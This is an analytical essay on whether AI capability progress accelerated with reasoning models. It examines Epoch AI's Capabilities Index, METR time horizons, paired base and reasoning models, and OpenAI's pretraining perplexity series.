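Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) separates tests for whether a break happened from methods for estimating when it happened. The date matters most for explaining what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI says the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, but the 90% interval for its date ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

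Taken at face value, this rules out the release of reasoning models as the start of the acceleration. The individual records support this. Between 9 April and 24 May 2024, the frontier rose by 5 points, from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither is a reasoning model. The online essay *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection about time horizons, dating the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and noting that several models without a built-in chain of thought lie on it. Epoch AI's search on METR's data instead found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two estimates are for the same measure but differ by seven months, which is a good reason not to rely much on either date.

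The ECI interval is also less decisive than it seems. Fixing the bend at 12 September, the day of the release, raises the sum of squared residuals from 138 to 159. But an analyst who chooses that date because of the release, without searching, estimates one fewer parameter. The AIC, which penalizes each estimated parameter, is then 44.0, compared with 43.6 for the April bend, so the two dates are almost equally well supported.

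Fitting a bent line can also date a sudden jump too early. Suppose reasoning models caused a single jump on 12 September 2024 and the trend was otherwise straight. A bent line can't jump, so it has to start climbing faster before that date to reach the higher scores that follow. With Epoch AI's 17 record dates and no noise, the best-fitting bend would fall in about January 2024, eight months too early. An estimated bend in April is therefore compatible with a cause in September, provided the cause produced a jump and not a lasting change of pace.

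This keeps reasoning models as a possible cause but weakens the claim that progress has entered a faster phase. If reasoning models raised scores in a single jump, the fitted pace is about 9 points a year both before and after it, and the estimate of 15.5 is partly an artefact of fitting a change in slope to data that contain a jump. If the pace really did nearly double in April 2024, the cause must have affected models released before o1-preview.

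## What the index shows for instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A jump is hard to distinguish from a change of pace with a single line fitted through all the records. Fitting a separate line to each generation of models can distinguish them, provided each generation has enough scores. There are enough scores for a rough answer on reasoning models, but not on instruction-tuned models, because the index has almost no data on the models that came before instruction tuning.

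### Five scores that could all be equal

The public ECI begins in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The extended table that Epoch AI compiled to look for a bend goes back to December 2021 and includes two instruction-tuned models from early 2022, along with several of the older kind.

| Model | Date | Instruction-tuned? | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | No | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
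| InstructGPT | Jan 2022 | Yes | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | Yes | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | No | 111.0 | 89.9 to 116.4 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | No | 114.6 | 98.9 to 118.8 |

A score of 107 lies inside all five intervals. The models' scores probably share some error, so the differences between them may be more certain than the intervals suggest. But the two instruction-tuned models are 14 points apart, further than any two of the others, so most of the variation must come from chance or from something other than instruction tuning.

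A proper test would compare a base model with its own instruction-tuned version. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, but GPT-3 isn't in the table because Epoch AI left out 2019 and 2020, having only two usable models from those years.

The launch of ChatGPT is no easier to test. No model set a record between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, so even a perfect index might have shown little change in November 2022.

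METR's time horizons reach further back, but only two of its record-setting models fall between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-3 had a horizon of about 9 seconds and an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 about 36 seconds, which is two doublings. Ge and colleagues date that GPT-3.5 model to March 2022, which gives a doubling time of about 11 months. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, its date is September 2023, which gives about 20 months. Both are slower than METR's long-run trend, so these data don't show that instruction tuning sped up progress, but two models are too few to be sure.

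### Why users noticed what benchmarks missed

The best evidence on instruction tuning comes from a direct comparison at OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and to rank GPT-3's own answers from best to worst. The team trained GPT-3 on the examples, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce answers that the second model rated highly.

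Contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but the two models scored similarly on standard tests. The scores below are for the largest models, which were given a few worked examples before each question. The middle column shows an earlier version of InstructGPT, before the team added another component to the training.

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT, earlier version | InstructGPT |
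|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likely next event) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on a text) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions on a paragraph) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
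| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on four of the eight tests and lower on the other four. Its average score was 1.6 points higher, but 0.3 points lower without RTE. The earlier version did worse than GPT-3 on six tests and averaged 7 points lower, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced the losses by mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning, which raised the test scores considerably but made little difference to how much the contractors liked the answers. An index built from these eight tests would have rated the earlier version well below GPT-3, although people much preferred it.

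Part of the explanation is how researchers give these tests. On multiple-choice tests, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and take the most likely one, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The worked examples also show the model what kind of answer to give. Users of GPT-3 had to supply all of this themselves. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. It answered that question properly only about half the time. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but only 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. So some of the improvement users noticed came from easier access to abilities GPT-3 already had.

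The tests also covered little of what customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team trained two versions of GPT-3 on large collections of test-like tasks phrased as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of them nearly 80% of the time.

The change did show up on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69%. An index that gave such tests more weight would have shown a jump. The lack of a visible phase in 2022 is therefore only weak evidence that instruction tuning mattered little, because the data are sparse and most of the tests measured something else.

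### Eight curves and a forecasting contest

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test for reasoning models. It compared eight curves by how well they predicted models it had not yet seen, whereas in its earlier search for a bend it had chosen the line that best fitted existing data.

It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a new mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The mathematics index combined results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and the MathArena collection of competitions. Most of the data start in 2023, but Epoch AI added a GPT-3.5 score from March 2022 to the ECI series.

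The test, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who updates as models come out:

1. Fit all eight curves to the models released up to a certain date, which for the ECI was June 2024.
2. Extend each curve and measure how far it misses the models of the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, fit the curves again and repeat.
4. Average the errors for each curve, with large errors counting extra.

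This makes it hard for a flexible curve to do best by fitting noise, because a curve that fits noise usually forecasts badly. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon before looking at the results, and also calculated errors for the next release alone and for horizons of 3, 9 and 12 months.

Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the smallest errors on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. In these fits, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models.

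Several other curves came close to the winner. Epoch AI repeated the comparison after removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the versions that used daily data, and counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as a near-winner. The near-winners for each measure included other accelerating curves, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It describes this check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

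The separate lines also had an advantage over the other curves, because using them requires knowing whether each future model will be a reasoning model, which nobody could have known in June 2024. Fitting a trend for reasoning models also requires at least two of them. The second reasoning model to set a record on the ECI was o1, in December 2024, so only forecasts made after that could test whether the trend was steeper. Epoch AI also chose this division after reasoning models had already done well. Cross-validation protects against fitting too many parameters, but not against choosing a hypothesis with hindsight.

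The three measures that agree are not independent confirmations, because the ECI already includes METR's results, FrontierMath and a mock AIME. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Testing this would require benchmarks in other fields that can distinguish between models over several years, and few exist.

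### What WeirdML shows

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best, though Epoch AI had few scores from before reasoning models.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, applies METR's approach to these tasks and reaches a similar conclusion. The time horizon doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

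But the individual estimates leave room for a jump:

| Model | Release | WeirdML time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | 4 to 51 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 1 to 3.5 hours |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | 6.2 hours | 4.2 to 10.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 14.5 hours | 8.6 to 24.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 37.7 hours | 21.6 to 62.4 hours |

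The horizon more than tripled in the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and the two models' intervals don't overlap. At one doubling every five months, it would have grown by about half. The doubling time was a little over five months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about six and a half months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6. This looks like a one-time jump followed by progress at about the same pace as before, or slightly slower. However, GPT-4's estimate is very uncertain, so the earlier pace could easily have been faster or slower.

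### Time horizons changed pace without a jump

METR's own time horizons show almost the opposite. When Epoch AI searched them for a bend, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. An acceleration of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. The date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than the ECI's bend in April does, but the scores around it contain no obvious jump:

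| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | Yes | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | Oct 2024 | No | 30 minutes |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Yes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Yes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Yes | 137 minutes |

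A non-reasoning model overtook o1-preview within six weeks, although the intervals around both estimates are wide. Progress was faster over the following year, with the horizon doubling about every four months from o1-preview to GPT-5, compared with about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that earlier stretch was unusually slow. The doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about six or seven months, so the speed-up looks larger if the comparison starts at GPT-4.

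The same data can also support a slowdown. Besides their two-part equation, Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's records up to November 2025. The curve fitted closely and was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which growth should level off. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when it is steepest. On that date the curve was between the 91 minutes that o3 had reached in April and the 137 that GPT-5 would reach in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. In February 2026, three months after the fitted records end, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling by reaching 12 hours, or about 7 without the public tasks.

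### Two lines, 4.7 points apart

In September 2026, Epoch AI analyzed the ECI again with more data and a simpler method. It drew one straight line through the scores of reasoning models that beat every earlier reasoning model, and another through those of non-reasoning models that beat every earlier non-reasoning model. Scores rise by about 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and by about 6 points a year across the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

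Keeping two lists, rather than searching for a bend in one, allows reasoning and non-reasoning models to be compared at the same date over a five-month period. In a single list of records, non-reasoning models disappear once o1-mini takes the lead, but in a separate list they continue until February 2025.

| | Reasoning line | Non-reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 |
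| 90% prediction interval | 133.3 to 140.6 | 127.3 to 137.7 | |
| 27 Feb 2025 | 143.8 | 135.6 | 8.3 |
| 90% prediction interval | 140.8 to 147.0 | 130.3 to 140.4 | |

On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the lines were 4.7 points apart. That is about nine months of progress at the older rate, or four months at the newer one. The gap is smaller than the 7.1-point jump in the earlier fit to 17 records, partly because that fit assumed the same slope before and after. By late February 2025, the gap had grown by another 3.6 points because the slopes differed.

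The prediction intervals for reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap widely in September 2024 and separate only just before GPT-4.5 came out. Each interval shows where the next record-setting model of that kind might score, so it includes both uncertainty about the line and the scatter of models around it. The overlap means that a good non-reasoning model could still have beaten a weak reasoning model at that point, not that the gap between the lines could easily be zero.

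Comparing closely related models gives another estimate of the gap, without using trend lines. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3. In the same table, R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1, a difference of 6.6 points. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day in July 2025. The one trained to think at length scores 144.8 and the other 139.0, a difference of 5.7 points. The gain is not always this large. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores only about 1 point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, released a month earlier.

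These pairs are better evidence of a jump than of a lasting difference in pace. If reasoning models had kept pulling away at the rates in Epoch AI's fit, the gap should have grown by about 4 points between January and July 2025, but it was slightly smaller in the July pair. This is weak evidence, because there are only two pairs, they come from different companies, and the individual scores are uncertain by several points. The pairs also don't show what caused the gain, although the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's measure of pretraining barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

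The September data also weaken the argument that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's older table, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3 and is dated 24 May 2024, so the frontier rises 5 points that spring. The newer table lists two versions of the model, one from May scoring 127.2 and one from late September scoring 132.7. The older entry apparently combined the September score with a May date. In the newer table, the best score rose only from 127.6 in April to 130.0 in June, and then to 136.6 with o1-mini. The mistaken date probably placed the fitted bend too early.

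### How much depends on GPT-4

The non-reasoning slope depends heavily on its first point because that point is much earlier than the rest. GPT-4 came out almost a year before Claude 3 Opus, the next model in the series, and the other nine records all fall within a single year.

Refitting Epoch AI's series without GPT-4 raises the slope of the non-reasoning line from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The reasoning line is then 1.3 times as steep as the non-reasoning line, rather than 2.2 times. The gap between the lines on 12 September 2024 changes little, from 4.7 points to 4.9, because that date falls among the remaining non-reasoning records, which keep the line at about the same height there even when its slope changes.

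GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The low end would give a slope of 8.8 points a year and the high end 4.7. Using the June 2023 version's score of 121.9 instead would give a slope of 8.3. The reasoning models' slope is much more stable, since removing any one of the 13 models leaves it between about 13.8 and 14.6.

An analyst can't simply drop GPT-4, because that would hide how long it took for anyone to release a clearly better model. Choosing data to get a neater line would also make the result meaningless. Extending the series backwards would put GPT-4 in context, but Epoch AI wanted to use the current index without adding models from before 2023. It starts the series with GPT-4 because it considers that model the first true frontier model in the standard data.

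The lower slope is the average pace over two years, including the long wait for a rival to GPT-4, while the higher slope is the pace from February 2024 to February 2025, once several laboratories had caught up. Extended back to March 2023, the steeper line would put a typical frontier model at about 116 points. GPT-4 scored 10 points more, which would put it about 11 months ahead of the trend. If so, the slow year was a return to trend, and reasoning models progressed about a third faster than non-reasoning models, rather than more than twice as fast.

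A difference of a third would still matter, but it is less certain than the close fit of the two lines makes it look. If we judge only by how closely the records follow each line, the gap between 14.2 and 10.8 points a year is unlikely to be due to chance. However, records can only rise, so they tend to stay close to a line, and models from the same period share errors.

### Which models count as reasoning

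The classification of models also affects the slope. Epoch AI treats every model through GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except seven named ones such as o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For simplicity, it treats every model after that date as reasoning, but several of these did not generate long reasoning before answering. Two of them scored higher than GPT-4.5 and would have extended the non-reasoning record. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.6 in July 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8 that September.

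| Non-reasoning series | Points per year | Slope ratio | Gap on 12 Sept 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ten records | 6.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 at 121.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| With Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max | 7.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Without GPT-4, with Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max | 10.7 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

Depending on these choices, reasoning models improved 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, but the gap stayed between 4 and 5 points. The rule doesn't affect the reasoning line, because neither Kimi K2 nor Qwen3-Max came close to the overall record at the time.

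The two later models also allow a small forecasting test of the two slopes. Epoch AI's line, extended past GPT-4.5, would have predicted 137.9 for Kimi K2 and 139.2 for Qwen3-Max, which is 2.7 and 4.6 points too low. The steeper line, fitted without GPT-4, would have predicted 141.3 and 143.5, both within a point of the actual scores. This favours the steeper line, but Qwen3-Max has an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Both models also came out after developers had learned a great deal from reasoning models, so their scores may not show how fast non-reasoning models would have improved without that knowledge.

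More data won't extend the comparison much further, because many newer models can answer with or without thinking and the index gives each of them a single score. In Epoch AI's July data, Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.6 points both with thinking switched off and with a large thinking budget. The index uses a model's best result on each test, so that score mostly reflects the thinking mode, and the index doesn't record how capable the model is without thinking.

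## What changed in training

Reasoning models score about 5 points higher on the ECI than comparable models without long reasoning, but it is unclear from the fitted lines whether they also improve much faster. Their training gives some reason to expect either a one-time gain or faster progress. Teaching a model to make better use of what it already knows should raise its scores once. If training keeps improving models as developers spend more on it, scores could rise for years, until developers run out of chips or money.

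### Answers that a computer can check

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person grades the answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
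3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the text of above-average solutions becomes more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

If the model writes eight solutions and two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time, and a better base model can solve more problems. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the scaffolding lets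 the model apply it.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If solutions in which the model double-checks a step are right more often, training makes double-checking more common, and solutions tend to get longer.

Longer reasoning raises scores because the model can build on what it has already written and correct it. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves a 20-step problem only 36% of the time. If it rechecks its work and fixes half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and solves the whole problem 60% of the time. Longer reasoning helps much less when the model lacks a fact it needs or can't recognise its own mistakes.

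### Four changes in one release

When OpenAI released o1-preview, at least four things had changed together. Reinforcement learning had altered the model. The model wrote reasoning tokens, the intermediate text before an answer. It used more inference compute, which also rises when a system makes many attempts in parallel and picks one. Developers also had better data, such as large sets of problems with checkable answers.

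Each of these can occur without some of the others. For example, GPT-4 used a chain of thought when a user asked for one. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a reasoning model's solutions, without any reinforcement learning on the small model.

Dividing the credit is difficult because the changes reinforce one another. Here are invented scores for one model on a mathematics test:

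| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 70% |

The total gain of 50 percentage points can be correctly split in two ways, depending on which change we add first. If we add long reasoning first, it contributes 5 points and reinforcement learning contributes 45. If we add reinforcement learning first, it contributes 10 points and long reasoning contributes 40.

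Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare the gains from reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold typically gave the same gain as increasing inference compute 100-fold, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute matched only about a threefold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach will require models to write far more reasoning tokens, which makes every answer more expensive.

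Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it notes that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking. Much of the benefit on those tasks still comes from teaching the model to use longer outputs well, so the effects of reinforcement learning and longer outputs are hard to separate.

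The ECI offers a rough way to isolate inference compute. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which spend more computation on each answer. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, they score only slightly higher than the standard versions:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
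| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. They measure what extra computation adds to a model that already reasons at length, so they don't show how much the move from short answers to long ones contributed. The gap seems to have grown, perhaps because OpenAI now gives Pro models more computation, or because extra computation helps more on the newest benchmarks.

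The release date of o1-preview is also a poor guide to when the method began to matter. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that a project called RLSlow gave OpenAI confidence in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, more than a year before o1-preview came out in September 2024. Unreleased reasoning models could have written training data for ordinary models before then, which would make any break at the release date less sharp. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI used them this way.

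### Pairs of related models

Comparing close relatives removes many other differences. Besides the three pairs already discussed, Epoch AI's table contains at least two more. Here are all five, with 90% intervals:

| Without long reasoning | Score | With long reasoning | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
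| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | 135.2 (124.3–136.9) | Flash Thinking (Jan 2025) | 136.2 (131.1–139.1) | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 137.1 (134.0–138.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |

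The two intervals overlap only in Google's pair. If the errors in the two Qwen scores are independent, the 90% interval for the gap between them runs from about 2 to 9.5 points, so there was almost certainly a gain, but its size is uncertain.

Some pairs are better matched than others. The Qwen models are the best comparison, because Alibaba released them within four days of each other, at the same size, as successors to one earlier model. DeepSeek built V3 and the first R1 on the same pretrained base and released them less than four weeks apart. The Kimi models came out almost four months apart. Ordinary progress over that time would account for about 2 points of the gap between them at the older pace in Epoch AI's fit and 4.5 at the newer pace. The newer pace would leave little of the gap unexplained. Google described Flash Thinking as an experimental model built on 2.0 Flash but published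 few details of its training.

The models without long reasoning had also learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on solutions from an early R1-type model, according to the V3 technical report. V3 then gained 4 points between December 2024 and March 2025 while still answering without long reasoning. Because both kinds of model benefited from the new methods, the gap between them is smaller than the methods' full effect.

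Even a perfectly matched pair of models would only separate the effect of pretraining from the combined effect of everything after it. R1 differs from V3 in its reinforcement learning, data, reasoning length and computation per answer, so the 6.6-point difference reflects all of these together.

A pair measures the gap at one date, which is what an analyst needs to find a level shift. A slope change would make the gap widen over time, and the pairs are too imprecise to measure that well. Epoch AI's fit implies that the gap widened by 4 points between the DeepSeek pair of January 2025 and the Qwen pair of July, but the measured gaps do not show this. However, the difference between those two gaps has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, again assuming independent errors, so a result this low would happen by chance about one time in 14 even if the true gap had grown by 4 points.

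A later comparison is consistent with a widening gap. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed for quick replies, scores 143.6, about 15 points below GPT-5.5. However, the two models may differ in size or pretraining as well as in how long they think.

### Progress in pretraining alone

OpenAI's perplexity series, from November 2026, covers base models before any reinforcement learning, so it separates pretraining from later training. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 scored 0.91 (40%), and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored 0.76 (47%).

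The base models hardly improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and thezvi dates the renewed gains to GPT-5.3. But OpenAI's ECI score rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, from 126.2 to 153.3. We would expect this pattern if most of the progress came from later training and longer reasoning, since a chain of thought doesn't lower perplexity. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a clearer example, because thezvi places them close together on the chart although they are 21 points apart on the ECI.

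The pause happened partly because companies chose to use their computing power elsewhere. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but only another tenfold for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), staying on the old trend would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025, when reasoning offered gains for less compute. This complicates the comparison of slopes. Models without reasoning may have improved slowly after 2024 partly because developers put less into them, so we can't tell from their trend how fast they would have improved if reasoning models had never arrived.

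*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a bent line to the series. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to AI's contribution to its own development.

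The ratio of 7.1 has the same weakness as the bend in the ECI, because the slow segment combines a rapid improvement with a long pause. A fall of 0.022 a year from March 2022 to February 2026 totals about 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for about 0.08 of that. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, the recent pace is about twice the pace of that step. If it dates from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, that step was faster than the recent pace.

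The ECI's growth rate did not change to match, at least at first. OpenAI's standard models gained 5.4 points from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about 15 a year, which is close to the rate for reasoning models since 2024.

### Whether the shape of the series is real

According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Several features of the test could distort the series.

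The test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). A developer can make a model better at predicting code by adding more code to its pretraining data, which Raschka mentions as one of the unglamorous choices that can produce gains. If OpenAI did this in 2026, log-perplexity would fall faster on this test than on general text. OpenAI left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes code prediction a poor measure of their ability.

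A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the series. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the series may not correct for this. Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 averages a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well averages 0.96. A later model that still averages 0.91 has improved by 5%, although the chart looks flat. An uncorrected change could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Microsoft proposes using bits per byte instead, which would avoid the problem by measuring the loss against a fixed amount of text.

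The size of the recent gain also depends on how low log-perplexity can go. It can't reach zero because some code is impossible to predict, but the actual floor is unknown. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3.

### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues proposed an equation in which base ability *b* multiplies a reasoning factor 1 + γ₂·*r*. It describes how one source of progress might take over from another. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. An S-curve that starts growing at a rate δ slows to δ · (1 − *b*) when it reaches a share *b* of its ceiling, so its growth rate halves by the midpoint and then falls towards zero. Reasoning can keep the total growing only while its own curve is still rising quickly.

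Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for any number of equally steep curves with evenly spaced midpoints. At first, all the curves contribute to exponential growth, and the growth rate falls a step as each one levels off. With two such curves, it halves when the first one flattens. For progress to speed up after that, as time horizons did after 2024, the second curve must be steeper.

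They also tried other shapes for *b* and *r*. The table gives the typical error of each fit in minutes of time horizon, calculated from their mean squared errors:

| Fit | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Product of two S-curves | 14 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 54 minutes |
| METR's single exponential | 18 minutes |
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |

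Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because they chose the single S-curve to minimise this error, while the other fits had different targets. Errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 12 minutes to the error, three times GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes, so a curve can have a low error in minutes and still fit the early years badly.

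The model's fitted dates imply a ceiling on time horizons. An S-curve less than doubles after its midpoint, which the fit puts at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for the reasoning factor. The two factors multiply, so without a new breakthrough, time horizons should never reach four times their June 2026 level. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. If horizons double every seven months, which the fitted model roughly matches until July 2026, they would reach about 8 hours in June 2026, and the ceiling would be below 32 hours.

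The same calculation predicts about 5.5 hours for February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, or 7 without the public tasks. Both measurements are higher than predicted, but 5.5 hours is still just inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. The two forecasts agree until the summer, so a miss in February counts against METR's old exponential as much as against the S-curves.

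OpenAI's perplexity series is a better test because it bears directly on the base models. If *b* passed its midpoint in November 2024, progress in base models should have slowed steadily after that. In OpenAI's series, they barely improved before that date and for about a year after it, then improved quickly. The series is an imperfect test because it measures only perplexity on code, while *b* also covers ordinary post-training, and because it includes only one company's models. Still, a single S-curve poorly describes progress that stops and restarts. Ge and colleagues allowed for new breakthroughs, but they expected the next one to be a new technology like reasoning, and this improvement came from the oldest part of the training process.

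The paired models are slight evidence against the idea that the reasoning factor grew quickly throughout 2025. ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a factor that multiplies the horizon should add points to the index. Rapid growth in that factor should therefore have widened the gap between paired models, but the gap stayed between about 5 and 7 points, except for a smaller one between Google's models. However, most of the pairs come from Chinese companies, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their model to the models that set records for METR's time horizon.

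### A slowdown that had not arrived

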